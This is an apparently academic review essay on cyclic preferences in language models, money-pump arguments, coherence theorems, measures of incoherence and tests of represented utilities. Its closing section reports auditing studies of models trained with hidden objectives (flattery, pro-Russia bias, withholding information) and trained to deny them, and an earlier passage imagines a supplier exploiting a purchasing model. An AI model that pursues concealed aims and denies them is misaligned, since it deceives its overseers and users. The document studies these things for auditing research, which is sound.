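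Studies of people suggest that such cycles may be rare. Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data and found that six of the eight had percentages outside the limits for a mixture of rankings, but only one by more than chance could explain. They then tested 18 new participants, not selected in this way, on three sets of gambles each. Only one broke the limits significantly, on two of the three sets.

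Counting cycles would not have identified that participant, whose single answers formed 29 of a possible 100 cycles on one set of gambles and 46 on the other. Some people whose answers fitted a mixture had as many as 55. Language models may differ from people here, but a high cycle count is equally poor evidence that a model has a settled cyclic preference. Some cases will also stay ambiguous however many answers a researcher collects. If a model gives each of the three answers in a cycle 60% of the time, the sum is only 1.8, and the percentages fit both a mixture of rankings and a settled cycle with frequent slips.

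## Whether cyclic choices make an agent exploitable or unstable

Even a settled cyclic preference is only a pattern in a model's answers. People who call a model with such a preference unreliable usually mean that someone could exploit it or that it would not stick to a goal. The money pump is the classic argument that it could be exploited.

Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A, and it accepts each time. After three swaps it has C again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

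Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example of a cycle that has a believable cause. In 1955, an academic can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She decides by prestige when the salaries are close and by money when they are far apart, so she prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. Her dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, she has her original contract and has lost $60.

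### What the pump requires

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The answers are dispositions to trade. A model that picks a kayak over a coffee mug in a questionnaire would also give up a mug to get a kayak.
- Holdings carry over, so the chooser faces the second offer with the item it got from the first.
- The chooser treats each offer as the only one it will ever get. It doesn't foresee the series or remember the earlier swaps.
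- It will pay something for every strict preference. Gustafsson defends a weak version of this, in which anyone who prefers X to Y must also prefer some slightly worse version of X to Y. The amount may be tiny.

A chooser that makes random errors also loses money to the trader, so losing money doesn't prove that a chooser has a cyclic preference. Suppose the trader makes 100 offers, each proposing the next swap in the series above, and the $1 fee is too small to change the chooser's odds of accepting.

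| Chooser, starting with C | Average loss over 100 offers |
|---|---|
| Has the cyclic preference and follows it 90% of the time | $90 |
| Flips a coin for every offer | $50 |
| Ranks A, B, C and follows the ranking 90% of the time | About $26 |
| Ranks A, B, C and never errs | $2 |

The last chooser pays twice to reach A and then refuses every further offer. The chooser above it has the same ranking but occasionally gives up A by mistake and then pays to get it back.

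### Foresight and plans

A chooser that knows the whole series of offers in advance can avoid the money pump by reasoning backwards. At the third offer it would swap A for C, so accepting the second offer would leave it with C and $3 poorer. Refusing the second offer would leave it with B and $1 poorer. It prefers B to C, so it would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping C and paying $1 for B. It pays the $1 for the swap it wants and stops there.

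*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online forum post, objects to the standard pump for this reason. Gustafsson agrees that the standard version is unconvincing. A trader who knows more than the chooser might profit even from a perfectly rational one, so the chooser's losses count against its preferences only if it knows about all the offers beforehand.

Philosophers have therefore looked for pumps that work on a chooser with foresight. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* relies on a persistent trader, who comes back after a refusal. That pump had a weakness of its own, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out to remove. Reasoning backwards assumes that the chooser would go on trusting its own good sense even after making an irrational choice, and it is hard to see why it should. The problem disappears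 if every choice that backward reasoning recommends also ends the series. Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump has this form. With the letters used here, the chooser holds C and knows that it will get up to three offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep C.
2. Swap C for A.
3. Swap C for B.

The chooser would accept the third offer because it prefers B to C. The second offer is therefore a choice between A and B, and it would take A. The first offer is then a choice between paying $1 to have C and ending up with A. Since it prefers C to A even at that price, it pays $1 for something it could have kept for free. If its preferences survive small changes in money, a longer series of offers makes it pay more than $1,000,000.

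The other way to escape is to plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all. If the chooser follows the plan while preferring the swap it is offered, it acts against everything it cares about at that moment, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes only because they are no longer cyclic. If adopting the plan makes it unable to accept, it has an option that the original problem did not include. The chooser might also care about not being pumped for its own sake, but Gustafsson compares this to worrying about sunk costs, because by the last offer it can no longer keep the original item for free.

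These answers are strong if the question is whether cyclic preferences are rational, though even that is open, since Rabinowicz questions whether exploitability always proves irrationality. But anyone deciding whether to rely on a language model wants to know whether it will in fact lose money. A rule such as "refuse any trade that completes a paid circle" would protect it whether or not philosophers approve. Gustafsson himself writes that his argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

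### Pumping a language model

In most of the surveys described so far, the model loses nothing by giving cyclic answers, because it keeps nothing from one choice to the next. After it picks the kayak, the conversation ends, and the next one begins with no kayak, no money and no record of the choice.

Some of these cycles could not become money pumps even if the model did hold something to trade, because the nature of an option can depend on the alternative. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, so staying at home is a different option in each comparison, and a trader would have to offer the same one each time. Gustafsson replies that the trader can specify the option as staying at home without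 being a coward, and that the pump works if the cycle remains. A researcher can similarly write the implied detail into every description and check whether the cycle remains.

A model that starts afresh in each conversation treats every offer as the only one, which is the one condition for exploitation that a well-informed human would not meet. Suppose a company uses a language model to approve purchases. For each offer, its software opens a new conversation, tells the model what the company now owns and how much money is left, and asks whether to accept. The model has no memory of earlier trades. A supplier who discovered a settled cycle in the model's choices could lead the company through it repeatedly until the budget ran out. Adding the list of past trades to the prompt would probably be the simplest protection, because a capable model should notice that the company once owned what it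 is about to buy.

The surveys by Mazeika, Chawla, Wang and their colleagues did not include a series of paid swaps, so they did not measure how much a model would lose. Measuring that loss would take an experiment with real consequences inside a task. A researcher could look for a settled cycle in the model's choices among three kinds of task, then give the model a long programming job and 100 credits to spend on running its tests. The model would also hold a ticket that determines which of the three tasks it does afterwards, and at intervals the software would offer to exchange that ticket for another at a price of one credit.

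The researcher would run this in three ways. In the first, each offer comes in a new conversation that states the current ticket and balance. In the second, all the offers come in one conversation, so the model can see its earlier trades. In the third, the model also gets the full schedule of offers in advance, including the upfront version. Three other tasks that the model ranks clearly would serve as a control for random errors. Losses that appear only in the first condition would mean that seeing past trades is enough to protect the model. Losses in the third condition that are well above those in the control would be the best evidence that a cycle in the answers makes the model exploitable.

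The size of the loss also matters. Economists measure it in shopping data with the money pump index. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example of a shopper who pays 11 for one bundle of goods when a second would have cost 8. Later, at different prices, the shopper pays 9 for the second bundle when the first would have cost 7. Each purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the bundle bought to the cheaper one. A trader who bought both bundles at their lower prices and sold them to the shopper at the higher ones would gain 5, a quarter of the 20 that the shopper spent. A second pair of purchases in the same example yields only 3 out of 24. The index averages such losses over all the cycles in the data.

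A similar figure for language models would be more useful than a cycle rate, because two models with cycles in 1% of triads might differ greatly in how much they would pay for each trade. If most cycles occur among near-ties, as seems likely for large models, even a small fee might stop the trading.

### Whether capable agents must maximise utility

If exploitable agents lose resources, a capable agent, or whoever trains it, has a reason to remove what makes it exploitable. Many writers on AI safety have concluded that advanced AI systems will end up maximising expected utility. The argument seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sums it up as practical advice that, whatever you care about, you do best by assigning consistent values to it and maximising their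 expected sum. The worry is that a system that pursues its goals very competently will get its way when those goals differ from ours. On this view, the fall in cycle rates as models get larger could be an early sign that they are moving toward maximising expected utility.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. Likewise, the chooser in the money pump maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes three swaps and loses $3, and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence, in this sense, is consistent with any behaviour.

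Shah's objection relies on utilities over entire histories. *Utility Engineering* instead fits utilities to described outcomes, and that fit can fail, as it did for the coin-flipper. A successful fit is therefore still informative. But Shah's objection and the program that always picks the alphabetically first option both show that a system described by a utility function doesn't necessarily pursue goals.

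*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training is one way to connect them. Developers increasingly reward models for reaching an outcome, and a model that wastes resources going in circles will earn less reward, so training should weaken that habit.

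Training plausibly removes cyclic choices that lower a model's reward. But this conclusion rests on a claim about how developers train models, and how widely it applies depends on what they reward. A coding model that kept undoing its own work would score badly, so training would discourage that. Training would put no such pressure on the model's choice between a kayak and a horse, unless consistency learned on one kind of problem spreads to others. Researchers could test whether it spreads by comparing how often cycles occur in rewarded and unrewarded kinds of choice, before and after this training.

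Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) attacks the argument at an earlier point. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems according to which any agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley goes through the cited theorems and finds that none of them has this content:

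- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It makes no mention of losses or exploitation. The theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey are of the same type.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.
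- The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies too, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but Thornley argues that they are not theorems, because they need substantial assumptions that may be false. Some defenders of the older argument reply that his definition of "coherence theorem" is too narrow, and that the phrase covers any result of the form "an agent that avoids this kind of loss has this kind of consistency". That dispute is partly about words, and the more important disagreement is about completeness, which Omohundro ignored in his argument.

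### Incomplete preferences

A utility function cannot describe an agent with cyclic preferences, because no single scale can fit all of the agent's strict preferences. It also cannot describe an agent with incomplete preferences, which cannot compare some pairs of options, such as a kayak and piano lessons. However, cyclic preferences and incomplete preferences have different consequences for the agent.

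Thornley's example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg or taking one away may not change that.

A trader can try to pump this agent too. The agent starts with the egg, swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference for or against either swap, so it might accept both and end up a dollar poorer, but it doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid this loss by never choosing an option if it prefers one it has already turned down. Once the agent holds the album, this policy rules out the egg minus a dollar, because the agent gave up the whole egg earlier. It can keep the album without going against any of its preferences.

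The same policy would also protect a chooser with cyclic preferences, but it would sometimes require the chooser to act against them. After two swaps in the original pump, the chooser holds A and can get C for another dollar. It gave up C at the start, when C would have cost it nothing, so under the policy it must refuse, even though it would rather pay the dollar for C than keep A. Thornley's proof that his policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences depends on strict preferences being transitive.

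Gustafsson offers a longer money pump meant to force an agent with gaps in its preferences to pay. He assumes that only the options still available should guide a choice, so the egg the agent once had is irrelevant when it holds the album. He acknowledges that the argument would fail if rationality required agents to keep to a plan whenever they don't prefer to break it, but he sees nothing irrational in breaking such a plan. To predict what AI systems will do, Thornley needs only that a system could follow his policy without doing worse by its own preferences, even if rationality doesn't require the policy.

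A language model can follow the policy only if it has a record of what it has turned down. The purchasing model in the earlier example starts every conversation afresh, so it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for a cheaper egg without being able to detect it. Its weakness would be the missing record, and keeping one would be a more natural fix than adding a utility function.

So incomplete preferences can be a stable feature of a competent agent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) similarly argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values cannot be compared, and that rational agents need not conform to expected utility theory. If this is right, there may be nothing wrong with a model that has no settled preference between a kayak and a course of piano lessons, even though its answers sometimes form cycles when it is forced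 to choose.

### What a cycle shows about each kind of instability

A cycle gives different amounts of support to the claims that people make when they call a model unstable.

A cycle counts as settled only if it survives repetition, reordering and rewording. A settled cycle is therefore evidence that the model's answers about those three options are consistent between samples and don't change with irrelevant details of the prompt.

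A settled cycle supports the claim that someone could exploit the model, provided that the model makes trades that match its answers, pays to swap an option for one it prefers, and cannot see the series of trades. The support is weaker if the model keeps a record of its trades.

A model's ability to keep to a goal through a long task is separate from whether its pairwise answers are transitive. Suppose a chess engine also answered questions such as whether it would prefer a kayak or a horse, and chose each answer at random. About a quarter of its triads would be cyclic, but every move it made on the board would still serve the same goal, and knowing its answers wouldn't help an opponent beat it. Conversely, a model could give perfectly transitive answers about 500 outcomes and still lose track of the purpose of a programming job halfway through.

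The engine has two unconnected parts, but a language model uses the same weights to answer questionnaires and to do its work, so its answers may be more relevant than the engine's. The subject of the questions also matters. If the engine had to choose between pairs of chess positions, it would compare their scores, and its choices would be transitive. Cycles among options that bear directly on a task are therefore more worrying than cycles among kayaks and horses.

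Such a cycle can cause harm even when no one trades with the agent. Suppose a coding agent prefers design A to B, B to C and C to A, and compares its current design with one alternative every evening. It could rewrite the program from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, losing a day's work each time. The conditions are the same as for the money pump, and a record of earlier designs would help in the same way. This is the most direct way a cycle could keep an agent from finishing a job, and researchers could look for it in the logs of agents that work on long projects.

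### Measuring incoherence in conduct

A better way to find out whether models behave consistently is to give them the same work many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to compare two ways in which an AI system might fail. It could consistently pursue the wrong aim, or it could be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no aim at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

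error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which unit tests, or small automatic checks, each attempt passed. Suppose a model's code passes a test in 60% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a pass is 0.4. The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.4 = 60%.

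The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 samples per question unless otherwise noted.

In all of these settings, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each science question by median reasoning length, and the attempts at each software problem by median number of actions. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups scored about equally well.

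That comparison matters because error-incoherence rises with the pass rate. For a single unit test with pass rate *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is simply *p*. A model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0%. A better and more dependable model can therefore have a higher figure. Since long and short attempts had similar test scores, this link is unlikely to explain the difference in their error-incoherence.

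Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the errors of larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that larger networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to follow it through a long series of steps.

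Averaging several attempts reduced the incoherence. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, formed groups of up to 32, and averaged the probabilities within each group. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model had a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, averaging four attempts would cut the variance to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because it usually cannot return to the starting point and try again.

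Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent and not to reflect "pursuit of any stable goal". Their measurements support the claim about inconsistency better than the claim about goals. Variance between attempts shows that the model reaches different outcomes from the same starting point, which could happen even if it pursued the same goal every time. The imitation experiment suggests something similar, since the larger networks had the right objective but still didn't pursue it consistently. To detect a change of goal, a researcher would have to look within a single attempt, for example by checking whether the model's later actions still serve the aim it started with.

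The researchers also chose tasks with a known right answer and, in their view, no serious flaw in the objective. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, most of the errors could come from models consistently pursuing it as the models improve. Low bias on science questions is therefore not evidence that a model would have low bias in a job with badly chosen rewards.

The results suggest that questionnaires and long tasks measure different kinds of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable. Hägele and colleagues found that errors did not generally become more consistent with capability, and became less consistent on some hard tasks. This contrast is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and measures. A direct test would measure the rate of settled cycles and the variance on long tasks in 20 or more models,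 then check whether the cycle rate predicts the variance after controlling for capability.

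## Weighing the results and checking the tests on models with known goals

The tests described so far give mixed evidence. The best models' answers contain few cycles, and a probe can read Gemma's preferences among tasks, but models don't write better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. To combine these results, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### How much a result counts

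Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on an explanation by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a result is under that explanation than under its rival:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model has a represented utility) / P(result if it does not).

The numbers in the table below are invented. The researcher assigns a 20% prior probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the model having a represented utility. The rival explanation is that some other orderly process, such as a forecast of public opinion, produces the answers. In the steering test, she finds a vector using lettered pairs and checks whether it also shifts choices in new formats, such as free replies.

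| Result | Probability with a represented utility | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are transitive | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Answers are not transitive | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Steering shifts choices in new formats | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 47% |
| Steering does not | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 9% |

Transitive answers are hardly any evidence here, because the rival explanation predicts them almost as strongly. Failing the transitivity test would be more informative than passing it.

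### Results that share a cause

If the two tests were independent, she could multiply 1.06 by 3.5 and get 3.7. If she then steered the model successfully in each of three new formats, she would multiply three factors of 3.5 to get 43, which would raise the 20% to 91%.

That is legitimate only if, under each explanation, success in one format doesn't change the probability of success in the next. But the vector might just draw attention to an option, and then it would succeed in all three formats for the same reason. She therefore needs the probability of the second success given the first. If this is 0.95 with a represented utility and 0.90 without one, the second success multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and so does the third. Together, the three successes multiply the odds by 3.5 × 1.06 × 1.06, or about 3.9, which raises the 20% to 49%.

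Much of the published evidence overlaps in this way. A low cycle rate, high held-out accuracy and similar utilities after rewording all follow from the model's answers being orderly, so together they count as little more than one result. A probe adds some evidence because it could have failed, but it is trained on utilities fitted to those same answers.

The most useful next test is one where the value explanation and the remaining alternative explanation predict different results. Asking Gemma which of two tasks it would rather skip is a good example, because value and attention predict opposite answers.

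### What each pattern of results supports

The next table assumes the researcher has averaged over both orders and used the controls described earlier. "Steerable" means that changing the quantity changes choices in the expected direction, and "conduct" means what the model does when nobody is asking it to compare options.

| Answers | Readable | Steerable | Seen in conduct | What the pattern supports |
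|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Claims 1 and 2 only |
| Ordered | Yes | No | Unknown | Claim 3. The quantity may be idle, or the researcher may have steered in the wrong direction |
| Ordered | Yes | Yes | No | A represented utility that the model uses to answer comparisons |
| Ordered | Yes | Yes | Yes | All five claims, for the persona she tested |
| Ordered | Yes, but it follows harm or approval where these conflict with goodness | Yes | Either | Evidence against a represented utility, since the model chooses by something else |
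| Ordered | No | No | No | Evidence against a represented utility, if the same methods find one in models known to have it |
| Ordered | No | No | Yes | A ranking that guides conduct by an unknown mechanism |
| Cyclic, but the cycles disappear with repetition, reordering or new labels | Either | Either | Either | Noise or bias. She should judge the corrected answers instead |
| Cyclic after every check, with steps that sum to clearly more than 200% | Either | Either | Unknown | A settled cyclic preference, so no utility function fits these options |
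| The same | Either | Either | Yes | A settled cyclic preference that could also waste resources or lose money |

A stable cycle among three options is evidence against a single utility function for those three. On a questionnaire with 500 outcomes, the model might still use a represented utility for the other 497.

Gemma-3-27B comes closest to the third row, although it makes nearly the same choices after researchers remove the vector. The evidence on conduct comes from separate studies and is mixed. Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose, while *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found no reliable effect on effort. A careful researcher would therefore list each kind of conduct separately instead of putting a single "yes" or "no" in the conduct column.

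### Three models that give the same answers

Each "no" in the table could mean that the model has no utility function or that the test is bad at finding one. Testing GPT-4o can't settle which, because nobody knows what its goals are. A researcher can check the test on models whose goals she has set herself, just as chemists check a new method on a sample whose contents they already know.

She could start with a random ranking of 200 outcomes, so that neither common sense nor public opinion would produce it. From one base model, she then makes three:

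- The *pursuer* learns the ranking by acting on it. It does simulated jobs, such as ordering supplies or allocating a budget, and earns more reward when the result is higher in the ranking. Its training contains no questions about preferences.
- The *answerer* learns only to pick the higher outcome in lettered pairs.
- The *role player* gets no training. A prompt describes a character with this ranking and tells the model to play it.

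She first checks that all three give nearly the same answers on a questionnaire. Cycle rates and held-out accuracy then can't tell them apart, so the other tests have to. These are the results she should expect if the tests work:

| Test | Pursuer | Answerer | Role player |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jobs, with no question about preferences | Follows the ranking | Does not | Follows it while the prompt is there |
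| The same jobs without the character prompt | No change | No change | Stops following it |
| Steering during the jobs | Changes the results | Does not | Changes the results |

Reading and steering a model's choices with a vector won't show whether the model is pursuing a goal or playing a role, because Gilg and colleagues could use the assistant's vector to read and steer Gemma's choices in prompted roles too. Removing the prompt should distinguish the two. They are harder to tell apart when the character was trained into the weights, because there is no prompt to remove.

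Before the researcher uses the answerer as an example of a model without the goal, she has to check how it behaves. Training on answers may give a model an inner scale that it also uses elsewhere, in which case she has accidentally made a second pursuer.

The tests for cycles also need checking against known cases. One model could be trained to choose between flats by squaring the difference on each attribute, which produces a fixed cycle and should break the triangle condition. Another could be trained on answers that each follow one attribute drawn at random, and it should not break the condition.

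With enough models of each kind, measured rates could replace the invented probabilities. If steering worked on 14 of 20 pursuers and 4 of 20 answerers, the ratio of the two rates would again be 3.5. The 95% interval would run from about 1.4 to 8.8, so even 40 trained models would give only a rough estimate.

### The simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues came close to making an answerer when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the simulated citizens' assembly. This raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. They describe the method as a way to reshape "underlying preference structures" instead of surface behaviour, but it trains the model's answers.

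It has two parts. The first adjusts the probabilities of the two answer labels to match the assembly's vote. If four of the six simulated citizens chose option A, the target probability for "A" is two thirds. The second part penalises any change in the model's activations, at every layer, on a general collection of instructions and replies. Training therefore pushes the model to answer preference questions differently while treating ordinary requests as before. This is likely to change the model's answers without changing its conduct, although the penalty doesn't guarantee that result.

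The test questions don't resolve this, because they use the same outcomes and format as the training questions. The team also reports that political bias visibly decreased on its chart of policy preferences, but the utilities on that chart also come from choices between two lettered options.

Only one reported result comes from a test that doesn't use lettered pairs. On the open-ended questions, the share of replies that named the option with the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues take this to suggest that the model still uses its underlying utilities. If they scored the trained model against its new utilities, there is another possible explanation. The model's answers matched the assembly's on most questions before training, so the old and new rankings probably often share a top option. A model whose open-ended replies had not changed could therefore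 still match the new utilities fairly often. The size of the fall is also hard to judge without the number of questions. It would be about one standard error with 100 questions and three with 1,000.

A better comparison would use only questions where the old and new utilities favour different options. If the model's free replies switched to the newly favoured option after training, the training changed more than the lettered answers. If the free replies still favoured the old option, the model learned only to answer the lettered questions differently. Until someone makes this comparison, the experiment is good evidence that training changed the model's answers, but very little evidence that it changed the model's values.

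### Planting a preference and recovering it

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* directly trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two utility functions, one with β = 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and one with β = 0.0045. It then estimated β from investments not included in the training, and got 0.000087 and 0.00456.

The economists write that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but by their own figures the targets are 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The misses are still tiny in practice. For an investment with a 10% return and a 30% risk, the larger miss changes the fitted value by 0.06 percentage points.

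So the fitting procedure can recover a known utility function. But training set the gap between the two labels' logits to the value the utility function implied, and the economists then estimated β from that same gap. The result validates claim 2 but doesn't help distinguish a pursuer from an answerer.

It also gives a cycle rate for models whose goals are known. The more risk-averse of the two trained models passed 95.8% of the transitivity checks, compared with 99.4% for the original Llama. One failure in 24 checks would produce the lower figure, so the difference may mean little, but training a model towards a single utility function does not guarantee perfectly transitive answers.

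Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted the preferences of 100 characters in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights, such as how much ceiling height mattered. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices, and the estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

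The researchers also asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at only 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports were not just guesses about what people usually want. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

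Choices were therefore the better way to recover a planted preference, at least before the extra training. The experiment also put 100 different utility functions into one set of weights, and the name in the prompt determined which one the model used, much as with the simulated politicians.

### An internal test on models that choose alike

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same kind of characters to test whether examining a model's internals can reveal a difference that its choices don't show. They compared two snapshots from their training of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. In the earlier snapshot, the weights behind the model's choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but the model's reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at only 0.25. In the later one, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody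 had trained the model to report anything.

The researchers then froze each snapshot and trained 32 small add-ons for it, one for each new character. This gave them 32 models that reported their weights accurately and 32 that didn't, all of which chose well. For each model, they estimated which parts of the add-on mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, and calculated how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The test doesn't require anyone to read the reports or know whether they are true.

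These results give rough likelihood ratios based on measured scores. The standard deviations were 0.26 for accurate reporters and 0.10 for inaccurate ones. If both groups are roughly normal, a similarity of 0.34 is about 11 times as probable for an accurate reporter as for an inaccurate one, and a similarity of 0.08 is about 4 times as probable for an inaccurate reporter. The two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues caution that the method can separate groups but not individual models.

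The 64 models are also far from independent. All the accurate reporters come from the later snapshot and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier one, so the scores could reflect some other difference between the snapshots. A stronger test would need many separately trained base models.

This is still the closest of these experiments to a comparison between a pursuer and an answerer. It uses two groups of models that behave alike on one task but have a known difference, which an internal test partly detects. However, the groups differ in how well they describe their choices, and a comparable experiment on values would need models that differ in what they do.

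### Models with hidden aims

Researchers who audit models for hidden aims have studied the opposite case, in which a model acts on an aim but denies it when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams examined a model trained to have a hidden objective, and three of them identified it.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models of this kind. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and withholding information from people who might harm animals. They planted each in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Another language model investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

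With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But success depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker method of discouraging confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger method. A preference test that works on 14 of 20 pursuers might work on far fewer if the researcher had trained them differently, so she needs to try it on models trained in several ways before she can trust the rate.

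Steering also produced false alarms. A vector meant to make the models more honest often made them claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. This is another reason to include models without the goal when testing a steering method.

Planted aims may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while an aim that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. An experiment in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) fits this concern. The researchers planted three aims in each of two models. One aim was to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. They found internal features connected with each aim, and suppressing these features strongly enough eliminated the planted behaviour. By contrast, removing the preference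 vector from Gemma left almost all of its choices unchanged. A removal test could therefore succeed on every model with a planted aim and still miss a utility that ordinary training has spread across many directions.

The AuditBench models would also be a good check on the preference questionnaire. A researcher could give the secretly pro-Russian model hundreds of lettered pairs, some involving gains for Russia, and fit utilities to its answers. If Russian gains ranked unusually high, the questionnaire would have detected an aim that the model denies when asked directly. If they ranked no higher than in the original model, orderly, harmless-looking answers would be poor evidence that a model has no other aims.
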